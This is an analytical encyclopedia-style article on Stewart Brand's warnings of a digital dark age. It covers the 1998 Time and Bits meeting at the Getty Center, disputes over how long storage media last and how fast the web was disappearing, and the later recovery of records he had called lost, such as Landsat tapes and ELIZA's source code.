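# Stewart Brand's warnings of a digital dark age

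## Brand's argument that fast-changing technology erases its own records

A digital dark age is a period that later historians know little about because its digital records have vanished or become unreadable. In 1998 and 1999 the American writer Stewart Brand warned that the world was already in one. Brand had founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of tools and books that became a handbook of the 1960s counterculture, and later the WELL, an early online community. *The Clock of the Long Now* (1998), an interview with him for the online magazine Edge, describes the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that he and several friends set up in June 1996 to get people thinking in centuries. Its first project was a mechanical clock that the computer designer Danny Hillis intended to run for 10,000 years, with a library beside it. Brand wanted to correct what he saw as civilisation's "pathologically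 short attention span", as Tim Cornwell reported in Times Higher Education.

Brand made his argument about records in two essays that share much of their text. *Civilization* magazine published *Written on the Wind* in November 1998, and *Library Journal* published *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* in February 1999. The Long Now Foundation has since republished both. The essays grew out of *Time & Bits*, a small meeting that the foundation and two Getty institutes held in Los Angeles in February 1998.

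### One file on a floppy disk

Brand gives the example of a letter typed in the early 1980s in WordStar, then a popular word processor, on a Kaypro computer running the CP/M operating system, and saved on a 5¼-inch floppy disk. By 1999 the letter could be lost in three ways. The disk itself could fail, which is called media decay. Brand estimated that magnetic disks and tapes last 5 to 10 years. Even if the disk was intact, there might be no drive that takes it. And even if the data could be read, there might be no program that could interpret a WordStar file, which is called format obsolescence.

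Refreshing, or copying data unchanged onto newer storage, protects against decay and the disappearance of old drives if someone does it in time. It does not solve format obsolescence, which Peter Lyman and Howard Besser, a librarian and an archivist from the University of California, Berkeley, called the "WordStar problem" in the *Time & Bits Conference Background Paper*. An owner who moved a letter from a 5¼-inch disk to a smaller one would still have a file that the word processors of 1998 could not open. Migration addresses this by converting the file into a newer format, usually with some change of detail. Emulation addresses it by making a new computer imitate the old one, so that the original program can run.

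Jeff Rothenberg, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999) that a later reader could not simply work out what a file's bits mean. A file is a row of ones and zeros, and the same row can stand for letters, a number, a sound or a picture. To read it as text, a reader must know how many bits make up a character. The writer could put that number at the front of the file as a key, but the reader would then need to know how long the key is, and a second key to explain the first would need a third. Rothenberg's sample row begins 01111. A reader who takes the first four digits as the key gets seven, splits the rest into groups of seven and reads it correctly, but one who takes the first five gets fifteen and produces nonsense.

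Real documents are even harder to read, because word processors and spreadsheets embed codes and formulas that only the original software interprets. Rothenberg concluded that a document file is in effect a program, and that the document exists only when the right software runs it. He allowed that someone might decode a plain sequence of characters by trial and error, which makes Brand's WordStar letter one of the milder cases.

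### Why progress destroys records

Brand opens *Written on the Wind* with a promise from Andy Grove, the head of the chip maker Intel, that digital information is forever. He contrasts this with a line from Rothenberg's 1995 *Scientific American* article: digital information "lasts forever--or five years, whichever comes first." Rothenberg later called this an "ironic observation" in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*. He explained that people assume digital documents are permanent because they can be copied perfectly, but a perfect copy of an unreadable file is also unreadable.

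Brand argues that digital storage media are short-lived, with magnetic tapes and disks lasting 5 to 10 years and CD-ROMs 5 to 15. Digital files also fail completely and with little warning, whereas analogue audio tape deteriorates gradually. Machines and formats disappear even sooner. Brand reproduces part of a list of dead computers collected by the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, including the Altair, the Commodore, the Osborne and the Kaypro, whose operating systems and file formats disappeared with them. He argues that civilisations need their records for centuries, but technology firms plan only as far as next year's upgrade and write software in a hurry, without designing it to last for decades.

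Rothenberg's figures support Brand's claim that storage media become obsolete before they decay, but give less support to the lifetimes he cited. Rothenberg put the practical life of a CD at 5 to 59 years and that of digital tape at 2 to 30, and noted that experts disagreed even more widely. He estimated that each medium would be obsolete in about five years. Brand had chosen lifetimes from the low end of a very uncertain range, but if the drives and programs needed to read a disc or tape disappear first, its durability rarely determines how long its records stay readable.

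Brand argues that rapid innovation causes the loss of old files, so more of it makes the problem worse instead of solving it. Each faster and cheaper machine replaces its predecessor, and everything that only the older machine could read is lost. "The great creator becomes the great eraser," he writes. Because he believed that obsolescence was accelerating, he expected the losses to grow. He put the half-life of data at about five years, named several bodies of research already lost, and claimed that there had "never been a time of such drastic and irretrievable information loss".

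Rothenberg was more careful on that last point. He knew of few well-documented, undisputed cases in which important digital records had been permanently lost. He explained that people save the documents whose importance they recognise while they can still read them, and may discover the value of the others too late. That is plausible, but it also makes the scale of the loss very hard to establish, and Brand's superlative went beyond his evidence.

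Brand's argument also assumes, without defending it, that better technology will keep being incompatible with what came before. David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, attacked this premise in *Are We Facing a "Digital Dark Age?"* (2011), the text of a talk in Berlin. He argued that no format in wide use in 1995 had since gone obsolete, and he could find no record that anyone had needed to migrate a current format in those fifteen years. He attributed this to the web. Once people publish documents for strangers to open with whatever software they like, a program that stops reading old files only becomes less useful. Before the web, a word-processor file was mostly read by the program that wrote it, and developers changed formats freely. Rothenberg and Brand had reasonably expected this to continue. Rosenthal suggested that if there was a digital dark age, it may have been before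 1995.

He was much less reassuring about media. Recordable CDs had turned out to need refreshing every two or three years, far sooner than even Brand had estimated. Brand's argument about short-lived storage therefore held up better over the first decade than his argument about formats, in which he blamed progress itself.

### Storage and preservation

Brand told Library Journal readers that "digital storage is easy; digital preservation is not," and the Long Now Foundation still heads its page on the digital dark age with a version of that sentence. Stored bits only have to exist somewhere, but preserving them takes constant effort and expense because somebody has to keep them catalogued, accessible and usable on current equipment.

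Lyman and Besser attribute the loss to a difference in how records survive: paper persists unless something interrupts it, while a digital record disappears unless someone renews it. A box of letters can survive a century of neglect in a basement, but a box of disks cannot. Brand adds that there is no business case for archives. Information makes money while it is current, but once it stops, its creators rarely have the incentive or skills to preserve it, or last long enough to do so. The work falls to libraries, universities and government agencies, which may lack the mandate or the money.

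Even an institution with money faces records that are awkward to revive. Brand takes four difficulties from Besser, who later directed New York University's programme in moving image archiving, according to a Library of Congress profile:

- **Viewing.** A book displays itself, but nobody can see what is on a CD-ROM without a machine to open it.
- **Scrambling.** People compress files to save space and encrypt them to protect privacy or sales. Lyman and Besser thought that an ordinary Microsoft Word file might well open in fifty years, and were far more doubtful about an encrypted one.
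- **Interrelationship.** A web page depends on links to other pages, which die or change. An archivist who copies a site has to decide how many links deep to go.
- **Translation.** A work behaves differently in a new medium. Watching a recording of a game is a different experience from playing it.

Brand also passes on a list of emerging best practices, most of it evidently from Lyman and Besser's paper, where the reasons appear. He recommends using the most common file formats, because someone is more likely to write a converter or an emulator for a format with many files. He also recommends avoiding compression where possible, since future software may not be able to undo it. Other practices are to keep a log of changes to the file, make multiple copies, and attach standard metadata, which is information stored with the object about what it is and how it works, because the person who creates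 a file knows more about it than anyone will later. His last suggestion is ink on paper. This was sensible advice for 1999, but by his own account nobody has a commercial reason to pay someone to follow it.

Surprisingly, Brand also declares in the same essay that the archivist's role of selecting what to keep is obsolete. Citing estimates by Michael Lesk of the research company Bellcore, he reports that the world's storage capacity has overtaken its data, probably for good, and writes, "We need never again throw anything away." A few paragraphs later, he says that keeping anything usable takes unending work. Both statements can be true if the first is only about storage. Every file can be stored without choosing among them, but an archive with a limited budget still has to choose which ones to catalogue, migrate and check. Brand understood the difference between storing files and keeping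 them usable, but did not apply it when he called selection obsolete.

Practitioners at the time saw the cost of preservation more clearly. In a November 1998 University at Buffalo release, the archivist Christopher Densmore predicted that the late twentieth century would be among the worst-documented periods in history because digital material was difficult and expensive to preserve. Terry Kuny, a Canadian specialist in digital libraries, had told a library conference in 1997 that the key task was deciding which digital resources to preserve.

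Rosenthal's figures from 2011 show how much the two activities can differ in cost. The Internet Archive, which collects copies of web pages automatically, held over 2 petabytes and cost $10 to $14 million a year. Portico, which preserves academic journals, cost $6 to $8 million a year for a collection that would reach about 50 terabytes when complete, or roughly twenty times as much per gigabyte. Rosenthal still gives Brand's remark some support, because he finds that human selectors cannot keep up with the amount of new material and that only highly automated collecting comes close. The volume of material, rather than cheap disks, may well have made selection by hand obsolete for the web.

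### The system that nobody can replace

Brand also feared old technology that stays in use. Corporations, public institutions and whole sectors of the economy depend on computer systems that programmers have been extending for decades. Each generation of programmers adds features in its own style, patches over old bugs and uses parts of the system for jobs nobody planned. Programmers call this a legacy system. No one understands it well enough to change it with confidence, so programmers experiment cautiously and hope their changes work.

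In *Written on the Wind*, Brand worries that the world's linked computers are growing into a single legacy system on which civilisation depends. It would work badly and get worse each year, with nobody in charge and nobody able to repair it or live without it. The year 2000 problem, the fear that programs would misread dates after 1999, was a current example in 1998, and Brand told Edge that the "ruckus" over it was correct. His only evidence for the global version is how smaller legacy systems behave.

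One fear is that files become unreadable because the industry drops old systems too quickly, and the other is that institutions suffer because they cannot drop theirs. The two are compatible because companies pay to patch old systems they still need, such as payroll, but not to keep obsolete WordStar files readable. In both cases, the builders planned for the next release and not for the decades after it.

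### Fast parts and slow parts

According to the Mail & Guardian's *Time for really long-term plans* (1999), Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) repeats the charge that the computer has become the great eraser. The book also divides a civilisation into six layers by their rate of change to explain where memory belongs. A Long Now Foundation page of 2015 lists them from fastest to slowest as fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. *The Culture Layer* (2021) quotes Brand as writing, "Fast learns, slow remembers." The fast layers try things out, while the slow ones restrain them and preserve what lasts.

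Brand's model is a conifer forest, where a needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, and a stand of trees over a couple of centuries. In the chapter reposted as *Pace Layering*, he explains that the quick parts respond to a shock while the slow parts can ignore it. The essays fit this scheme closely. Records once held in culture, on parchment and in libraries, had moved onto equipment that changes at the speed of commerce, so preserving them now depended on the layer that loses information fastest. Under this scheme, technology can keep changing quickly as long as something slower constrains it.

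The layers are an analogy, which Brand illustrates but does not test. He has since drawn a rather different conclusion from them. In *Elements of a Durable Civilization* (2024), he argues that global civilisation is robust because it is so complex, whereas in 1998 the complexity of its computers frightened him. These views are compatible if complexity is healthy in layers that check one another but not in a heap of patches, though Brand gave little sign in the earlier essay that the healthy kind might prevail.

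### Who would make the engineers care

Brand was less confident than Hillis that engineers would solve the problem on their own. Hillis held that engineers already knew how to deal with digital degradation and similar problems, and lacked only the habit of thinking long-term. He expected that early in the 2000s people would see that they stood at the beginning of something, with the years 3000 and 4000 ahead of them, and that the engineers designing the next medium would then "naturally think about how it lasts". Brand quotes this and answers, "Hillis is more of an optimist than I am." He thought engineers would never take the problem seriously enough unless librarians and archivists kept insisting on long-lived media.

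Brand's position follows better from his own premises. If durability earns a company nothing, an engineer who sincerely believes in the year 3000 still has to ship next year's product. He also had a precedent in acidic paper, which nineteenth-century mass production had put in libraries and which turned brittle. Lyman and Besser describe how manufacturers changed how they made paper after a campaign in which a preservation commission did most to alert the public. Yet three months before the Library Journal essay, Brand had ended *Written on the Wind* closer to Hillis's view, hoping that programmers would start writing the year as 01998, "at first frivolously, then seriously."

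In January 2008 Microsoft announced that its Office programs would stop supporting some very old file formats. Rosenthal recounts that customers rebelled and the company gave way in less than a week. He adds that CD drives were still universal fifteen years after Rothenberg's article because so many people owned CDs and compatibility cost manufacturers so little. Customers with old files had more influence than Brand supposed. But they defend what they still use, so the archivist's problem of preserving records nobody currently wants remains much as Brand described it.

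### The phrase

Brand did not coin the term "digital dark age". Kuny used a form of it in the title of his 1997 conference paper, "A Digital Dark Ages?", and Rosenthal notes that Rothenberg had described the problem in 1995 without the phrase. Brand himself credits the idea to Hillis, who suggests in the 1999 essay that the present may be "a maddening blank to future historians--a Dark Age". In 2015 Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, told American scientists that they were living in a digital dark age. In response, Overland's *The digital dark age* (2015) called the framing alarmist but partly true.

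The comparison between a digital dark age and the early medieval one is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Rosenthal's admittedly simplified account, early medieval Europe is obscure partly because people wrote less in chaotic conditions, and partly because monks copied ancient works in preference to the chronicles of their own day. Only the second problem applies to the late twentieth century. People wrote more then than in any earlier period, but someone still had to decide that their records were worth the labour of copying.

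## The 1998 Getty Center meeting on digital continuity

Brand worked out much of this argument at a meeting called "Time and Bits: Managing Digital Continuity", held from 8 to 10 February 1998 at the Getty Center, a new arts complex in Los Angeles. Digital continuity meant keeping digital records readable and usable as machines, programs and formats change. The Long Now Foundation's *Time & Bits* (1998) site lists the Getty Conservation Institute and the Getty Information Institute as sponsors and the foundation as their collaborator. The Conservation Institute helps preserve cultural heritage, and the Information Institute, since closed, worked to make it available over computer networks.

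The Long Now Foundation lists twelve participants, most of them from technology and the media. They included Brand; Hillis, by then a vice president at Disney; the musician Brian Eno; and Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*. The list also includes Brewster Kahle, who had founded the Internet Archive in 1996; Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality; Doug Carlston, who had co-founded the software publisher Broderbund; and John Heilemann, who covered Silicon Valley for the *New Yorker*. Lyman and Besser also attended, and Margaret MacLean and Ben Davis represented the two institutes. A January notice on the Conservation DistList, a mailing list for conservators, had announced fourteen participants, including Bruce Sterling and the futurist Paul Saffo, who are not on the final list. Nobody on that list worked for a company that made computers, operating systems or disks, although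 Brand blamed the rapid turnover of those products for the problem.

In the Long Now Foundation's *Time Bits and Nickel*, Julie Momméja describes an online forum that accompanied the meeting, running from October 1997 to June 1998 and drawing hundreds of messages. Archivists who had not been at the Getty joined in, including Luciana Duranti, who argued that trustworthy custodians, not technology, had preserved documents for six thousand years.

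### What the organisers wanted

The Long Now Foundation noted in its announcement that other organisations were already studying the technical questions, such as how long media last and how to refresh or migrate data. It saw a gap between that work and the social and economic questions, and it wanted the meeting and the forum to produce recommendations. Brand was more ambitious. He told the reporter Anne Pierce that the aim was to start on a long-term path to solving the problem, so that people could keep any digital artefact alive for as long as they needed it, even across gaps of decades. *Wired* published his remarks just before the meeting in Pierce's article, *Culture and Technological Obsolescence* (1998).

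MacLean and Davis expected much less from the meeting. In *Time & Bits*, a radio interview recorded three months before it, Kahn (1997) asked them what they hoped would come of it. MacLean replied that they did not intend to find a solution, "certainly not in the first meeting". She wanted a series of meetings with different groups, and enough publicity to bring in the people who could act.

Kahn then asked whether the answer might be to slow down and record less in digital form until someone found a lasting medium. Davis said no, because nobody could stop the technology from developing and the Getty could not tell companies to slow down. It could only recommend good practice and include the industry in the conversation. Davis also thought that companies had to create new standards to create new industries. He saw little harm in this for advertising or cars, but a great deal once the same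 system held a people's collective memory.

His remedy looks weak given his own diagnosis. If companies use new standards to open new markets, an invitation to discuss the long term gives them little reason to stop. Davis answered that people in the industry already knew they had a problem and wanted institutions like the Getty to take the long view for them. MacLean denied that the Getty was picking a fight with anyone and said it was "just having them over."

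### The background paper

In the paper that participants were to read beforehand, Lyman and Besser argued that people realise late, with every new medium, that its early works are disappearing. The first television broadcasts went out live. Broadcasters later recorded programmes but soon reused the tapes, and archives that did keep tapes discovered that tape decays. The cost of saving this history was only becoming acceptable in the 1990s, as a market developed for old programmes.

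People noticed the damage to acidic paper, too, only when few owners would still pay to save the documents. Lyman and Besser hoped to do better with digital records because engineers could still redesign the medium. They also described a new practice called life-cycle management, in which archivists get involved when someone creates a document instead of waiting until it is at risk.

Lyman and Besser also raised a legal obstacle, which is not among the four difficulties Brand took from Besser. Copyright law let libraries copy printed works to preserve them, but publishers were starting to license digital works under contracts that gave no such right. An earlier task force on digital archives had suggested that certified archives might have to keep their holdings closed to the public until copyright expired. They asked who would pay for an archive that nobody could use.

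The paper's more alarming claims were less reliable. Lyman and Besser warned that most computers' clocks would not let them run past 1999, and that the new century might begin with the loss of most of its digital memory, which did not happen. They also wrote that neither magnetic nor optical media were rated to last fifty years, even in ideal conditions. Kaplan, in *A Vision For The Past*, her *Los Angeles Times* report on the meeting, cited longer estimates from the National Media Laboratory, a research group backed by government and industry. The laboratory expected magnetic tape to last 20 years at room temperature and 50 in cool, dry storage, and CD-ROMs to last 50 and 200 years under the same conditions.

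The laboratory's estimates also varied widely with disc quality. It estimated that a CD-ROM from a high-quality brand would last 50 years, but only 5 if the estimate had to hold for all major brands. Much of the disagreement about how long discs last may therefore have arisen because people were referring to discs of different quality.

### Too much to save, or too little

According to Kaplan, the participants agreed that a chunk of history could vanish for good unless engineers and archivists acted soon. In *Written on the Wind*, Brand reports Hillis's view that earlier ages left good raw data on clay, stone, parchment and paper, while records made since the 1950s increasingly disappear into a "digital gap".

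MacLean worried that museums and archives were spending scarce money on digitizing originals, which left less for conserving them. If the digital copies then failed, the institutions would have spent money on lost copies at the expense of the originals. The Getty itself was putting about $5 million into electronic catalogues for other Los Angeles museums and libraries. Marilyn Schmitt of the Information Institute defended such projects in the same report. She argued that if people went to computer networks for all their information and found no history there, they might stop paying attention to history.

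Kahle told Pierce that people are alarmed when they first realise that nobody is archiving most digital culture, and only later see how much they could do with the thoughts of tens of millions of people "in computable form". Davis thought that Kahle's approach might mean that nothing had to be discarded, but he immediately asked how anyone would then decide what was valuable. Pierce considered this a central question for the meeting, because no individual could read through so much material without new tools.

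Cheap storage would not remove the need to decide what to keep. Besser again raised the problem of how much to keep around a linked page, and Kaplan reports Eno's fear that until archivists could answer such questions, they would save tax returns instead of cultural works, because tax returns are more straightforward. This is a good objection to Brand's later claim that nobody needs to select any more, because an archive that doesn't choose will still end up with a selection made up of whatever was easiest to capture.

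Lanier asked on the forum how long an archived document would stay intelligible. He distinguished traditional documents, which a reader simply looks at, from interactive works, which need a particular combination of machine and software. He had spent months finding working parts for a 1982 Commodore 64, a computer that had sold in the millions, and concluded that even a very common machine eventually becomes impossible to reassemble.

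### How fast the web was vanishing

Lyman and Besser reported Kahle's finding, from research at the Internet Archive, that half of the web disappeared every month even as the whole doubled every year. *Not Your Parents’ Web* (2021), a post by the WS-DL research group at Old Dominion University in Virginia, quotes Kahle's November 1996 estimate that the average online document lasted 75 days.

The two figures do not agree. If pages disappear at a constant rate, whatever their age, the half-life (the time in which half of them disappear) is the average life multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If half the pages disappear in 30 days, the average life is about 43 days. If the average life is 75 days, the half-life is about 52 days, and only a third of the pages disappear in a month.

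In *The Average Lifespan of a Webpage*, a guest post for the Library of Congress, Taylor (2011) traced three widely repeated averages to Kahle: 44 days in 1997, 75 in 2001 and 100 in 2003. If half of webpages disappeared each month, their average lifespan would be almost exactly 44 days, so the 44-day figure and the monthly loss of half may be the same estimate in different forms.

Five months after the meeting, Lyman and Kahle (1998) wrote in *Archiving Digital Cultural Artifacts* that the typical web page was only about two months old, because the web was changing and seemed to be doubling yearly. This figure is the age of existing pages, not their full lifespan. Growth explains little of why the pages were so young, since if the web doubled every year and no page ever vanished, half of all pages would be at least a year old. With yearly doubling and a constant rate of loss, an average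 lifespan of 75 days gives an average age of about 66 days, and a lifespan of 43 days gives about 40. Two months therefore fits the 75-day estimate better, provided that Lyman and Kahle counted from a page's creation and not from its last revision.

Other researchers found that pages lasted far longer than Kahle had estimated. The dermatologist Robert Dellavalle and his colleagues checked the web addresses in the footnotes of three leading journals and found that only 13 percent had stopped working 27 months after publication. At either of Kahle's rates, almost none would have survived for two years. *Web Sites Are Here Today Gone Tomorrow* (Weiss 2003) reported this result alongside Kahle's figure of 100 days. Scientists presumably cite more stable pages than most, but Wallace Koehler followed 361 randomly chosen addresses from December 1996, a month after Kahle's 75-day estimate, and found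 a half-life of about two years.

Part of the difference probably comes from how people define a lost page. As Taylor explains, an address can keep working after its owner has replaced everything on it, and a page that seems to have vanished may have moved. Counting each rewritten page as lost gives a much shorter lifespan than checking whether the address still works. The Internet Archive was also copying the web only about twice a month, so its copies could not show exactly when a page disappeared.

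Historians can reasonably count a rewritten page as a loss, because the earlier version is gone unless someone copied it. Kahle's estimates may be roughly right for versions of pages but are poor evidence that whole pages disappeared within weeks. In 2021 WS-DL announced a study of at least 25 million addresses that would examine changes in content as well as dead links.

### A disputed quotation

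The best-known remark from the meeting is that the net has no memory, and that this is "no way to run a civilization". Momméja's chapter for the Long Now Foundation credits the remark to Kahle, but her earlier abstract in *Time, Bits and Nickel* (2023) credits the same passage to Brand. In the abstract, the quotation begins with "Brewster Kahle pointed out", which Kahle is unlikely to have said about himself.

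Brand had also used the phrase before the meeting, when he told Pierce that losing all data and programs every ten years "is no way to run an information economy or a civilization". Kahle copied Pierce's article to the forum on 9 February, so he had evidently seen the line, and in 2003 he told Weiss that the short life of web pages was "no way to run a culture". Most likely Brand was the speaker, repeating Kahle's observation about memory and adding his own judgment.

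### What came of the meeting

By the summer of 1998 the organisers had put transcripts and papers online, according to *Preservation News* in *College & Research Libraries News*. MacLean and Davis (1999) then edited the proceedings for the Getty as a short illustrated book, *Time and Bits*. In a foreword, Barry Munitz, the president of the Getty Trust, wrote that the means of preserving digital records lagged far behind the technology for making them.

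Momméja concludes that the meeting offered a range of options rather than the solution Brand had talked of. The closest thing to the promised recommendations was the background paper's list of good practices, which predated the meeting.

Lyman and Kahle turned the discussion into an agenda for further work, though they said they meant to define problems, not propose solutions. They asked for a public standard for video, web addresses that stayed the same when a site changed, and laws that would let libraries and archives keep digital works. They also wanted archives to exchange collections across borders. Both copies of the Internet Archive's collection were in the United States, where a change in the law could make some of it illegal to hold.

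Kahle's suggestion of tiny etched nickel disks led to the Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk. Brand's essays took the warning to a wider public. MacLean and Davis had been collecting what MacLean called "horror stories" of lost data before the meeting, and Brand used similar stories to make his case.

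## Records that Brand called lost, and what became of them

Brand named only a few examples to support his claim that the world was losing information on an unprecedented scale. Several turned out to be recoverable, and people had begun rescuing some of the tapes before he wrote.

### Landsat and other satellite tapes

Brand told *Library Journal* readers that data "from the 1960s and early 1970s" from Landsat, a series of American satellites that record images of the Earth's land surface, lay on countless reels of unreadable magnetic tape. None of the data can date from the 1960s. The first satellite began taking images in July 1972, according to *Looking into the past to see the future on Earth Observation Day* (2016), by the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the archive. Brand may have been thinking of the programme's funding, which began in the late 1960s.

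Brand was right about the state of the tapes. *Landsat yesterday and today* (Faundeen, Williams and Greenhagen, 2004) explains that the earliest images were on wide-band video tape. After two decades of poor storage, the tapes were deteriorating and the neglected processing system could no longer interpret them. With initial money from NASA, the USGS copied more than 21,000 tapes from the 1970s onto stable media, making data that Brand had called lost usable again.

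The USGS had already begun copying newer tapes in December 1992. Werner (1993), in *Status of the Landsat thematic mapper and multispectral scanner archive conversion system*, reported that it had to copy almost 320,000 images taken since 1979 by one Landsat instrument and more than 200,000 taken since 1982 by another. Some tapes had turned sticky even in controlled storage, because moisture had broken down the binder that holds the magnetic coating together. Staff baked them in a specially built oven, which worked every time and improved some of the images.

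The largest recovery came later, from foreign ground stations that had received Landsat images directly and kept them in their own archives. Partly because the images were held there, nearly two thirds of the data collected between 1972 and 1999 was inaccessible for a long time. In 2010 the USGS began to gather these images from about 35 stations. Some stations sent modern copies, and others sent crates of old tapes, many of them badly deteriorated. By the end of September 2016 the agency had added 3.9 million historical images, more than half of its archive of nearly 7 million, and it expected about two million more.

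The USGS did lose one set of digital originals. The first three Landsats carried a television-style camera called the Return Beam Vidicon. According to its page *Landsat Legacy*, the agency purged all of the camera's digital data, apparently because they were incompatible with its computers, and disposed of the last known tapes in 2003. That was four years after Brand's warning to librarians. The images survive on film, which the agency scans on request for $30 a frame.

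Ben Davis's example in the 1997 radio interview was also a satellite record. He said that NASA's original tape of the Earth photograph Brand had used for the *Whole Earth Catalog* was no longer readable. The photograph survived in print, though a printed copy may carry less detail than the original signal. Davis did not say which tape he meant or who had tried to read it, so his claim is hard to check.

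Other teams have since read NASA tapes of a similar age. According to Moonviews, the website of the Lunar Orbiter Image Recovery Project, researchers working in an abandoned McDonald's at NASA's Ames Research Center recovered 1960s spacecraft pictures of the Moon and data from the early Nimbus weather satellites. NASA (2023) described a wider programme to read its historic Earth science tapes, save every bit in its original format and add the metadata that scientists need to find the data. GeoConnexion's *Discovery of lost early satellite data helps understand Earth's climate* reports that scientists found tapes of late-1970s data that they had believed lost and that nobody had looked at for 30 years.

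### The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

Brand's broadest claim was that "all of the early pioneer computer work" at places such as the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was lost, however carefully people had recorded it. MIT has a collection called the Tapes of Tech Square, named after the office complex that housed the laboratory. According to MIT's description, quoted in *Interesting MIT links* (Salz, 2025), a message to a Unix history mailing list, the collection contains digital copies of backup tapes from the laboratory and the neighbouring Laboratory for Computer Science, dating from 1973 to the early 1990s. The rescue project's documents also go back to the early 1990s, so work to save the tapes was under way several years before Brand declared their contents lost.

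Some of the material is older than the official description suggests. In *ITS version 671 from 1971 found*, Brinkhoff (2020) announced a "rather complete" copy of the 1971 files from the laboratory's PDP-10 computer, on a tape that earlier workers had overlooked. MIT lets him study the files but not publish them, although it did release those of the adventure game *Zork* at his suggestion. The 1971 files are therefore no longer lost, but most historians still lack permission to read them.

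The copies are also flawed. Brinkhoff (2025) often had to work out from a tape's contents which machine it came from, and some records are missing data at the beginning or end. Kossow (2025), a specialist in recovering old software, complained that one of the people who copied the tapes had saved the results in an undocumented file format of his own. The project was meant to rescue files from obsolete equipment, but later readers had to decipher this new format. Other tapes may be gone. Another contributor to *Interesting MIT links* had asked about the backups of one of MIT's oldest Unix machines, and the professor who had run the group did not know what had happened to them.

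The collection contains little or nothing from the 1960s, when much of the pioneering work took place. One famous program from that decade has since been recovered, though not through this collection. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT's Project MAC, a research programme in the same complex, rather than at the AI laboratory. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay et al., 2025) recounts that nobody saw the original code for at least 50 years. A near-copy in the programming language Lisp spread across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and because the original was missing, researchers came to believe wrongly that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp.

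In 2021 Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of ELIZA among Weizenbaum's papers. Scanning software could not read the faded print and cryptic abbreviations, so two members of the team typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand. Rupert Lane then compiled the code on a modern machine that emulated an IBM 7094, running a restored copy of the operating system that Weizenbaum had used. Several functions were missing, including one called LETTER that appeared in no manual. The team inferred what LETTER did from the code that called it and wrote a replacement. They also corrected one wrong character, and ELIZA ran on 21 December 2024.

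The restored program reproduced the conversation that Weizenbaum had published in 1966, except at two points. Lane and colleagues calculate that 96% of the running code is exactly as they found it. They left in a bug that crashes the program when a user types a number, because they wanted to preserve the original. They also found a working mode that let users teach ELIZA new replies, which Weizenbaum's paper mentions only in passing.

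ELIZA's recovery supports Brand's advice to keep copies in ink on paper more than his claim that the work was irretrievable. It also took a team with rare expertise in dead programming languages, and an emulator that other enthusiasts had spent years building, and few programs are famous enough to attract that much effort.

Old tapes can also last much longer than the 5 to 10 years that Brand gave them. Jacobs reports in *Lost Unix v4 source code from 1973 recovered from decades-old magnetic tape* that specialists read the only known copy of an early version of the Unix operating system after half a century. Kossow, who led the work, called it easy compared with other such recoveries. Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory left backup tapes from 1972 to 1990, and the Online Archive of California's *Dump And Restore Technique (DART) backup tapes* lists a copy made for readers in 2011.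 These cases are a biased sample, since rescued tapes are more likely to make news than discarded ones.

### Minsky's letters

In *Written on the Wind*, Brand wrote that historians of science could read Galileo's technical correspondence from the 1590s but not that of Marvin Minsky, a founder of the MIT laboratory, from the 1960s. At least some of Minsky's correspondence from that decade is readable. The US National Library of Medicine has put online *Letter from Joshua Lederberg to Marvin L. Minsky*, from August 1963, in which Lederberg, a geneticist, thanks Minsky for some tapes and reports solving a problem about rearranging matrices. The library lists Lederberg's papers as the source. The same papers include *Letter from George E. Forsythe to Marvin L. Minsky* (1964) and a letter that Minsky wrote in 1955.

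These letters survived on paper in a correspondent's files, as most earlier scientists' letters did. Brand's example was therefore odd for a warning about digital records, unless he meant electronic messages, which he did not say. Digitizing Lederberg's letter did introduce a small hazard, since the library's software misread the name as "Hinsky". Readers can still find the letter because someone entered the right name in the catalogue.

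It is less clear how much of the correspondence survives. The entry *Minsky, Marvin Lee, 1927-* in the archive directory SNAC lists interviews and other people's collections but none of Minsky's own papers. Such directories are incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that the correspondence is lost.

### WordStar files

Brand told readers that their old WordStar files were "as unrecoverable as if they never existed". Those files were on a great many private disks, whose fates must have varied with how their owners stored them and whether anyone found a working drive. If a disk is still readable, Brand's claim is far too strong, because the format was a minor obstacle to recovering plain text. WordStar saved text as ordinary characters with formatting codes among them, and changed one bit in the last letter of most words. A programmer who knows this can restore the wording, though not the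 layout, with a few lines of code.

### How the Long Now Foundation lost its own forum

The Long Now Foundation, which Brand helped to set up, lost an online forum where it had been collecting stories of digital loss. It described what happened in the first post of the blog category that replaced the forum (Long Now Foundation, 2007). The foundation depended on grants for particular projects, and during a lull about two years earlier, nobody looked after its servers for several months. Strangers used one of its open wikis to trade files, which did no permanent damage. Then a fan failed, a server overheated and one or two drives failed.

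The foundation had mirrored the drive, so a second drive received a copy of everything written to the first. Mirroring protects data when one drive stops working, but not when the data is corrupted, because the system copies the corruption too. The foundation ended up with two drives containing what it called "exactly the same worthless data". The first version of the forum was among the losses. It was separate from the discussion that accompanied the Time and Bits meeting, which the foundation still lists on its archive site.

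Afterwards the foundation started making regular backups on separate machines, so that staff could search older copies for a sound one. It also began storing important collections, including its database of languages, on servers at Stanford University. Brand had told librarians that preservation takes constant effort and expense, but his own foundation had let both lapse for a few months. The hardware failure would have mattered much less if someone had been paid to watch the machines, and no format had become obsolete.

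### A half-life of five years

Brand gave no source for his statement that the half-life of data is about five years. If the rate of loss is constant, the share of data still usable after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/5), so about 13% of what remains becomes unusable each year. After the 27 years from 1999 to 2026, or 5.4 half-lives, about 2.4% of the data usable in 1999 would still be usable. Brand also believed that obsolescence was accelerating, which would make the share smaller.

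A direct test would require a census of the data that existed in 1999, but the comparison with radioactive decay is doubtful even without one. Atoms decay independently and permanently. Landsat tapes, however, became unreadable in large batches when their equipment failed, and millions of images later became usable again. The Long Now Foundation lost its whole forum at once because it had no system administrator.

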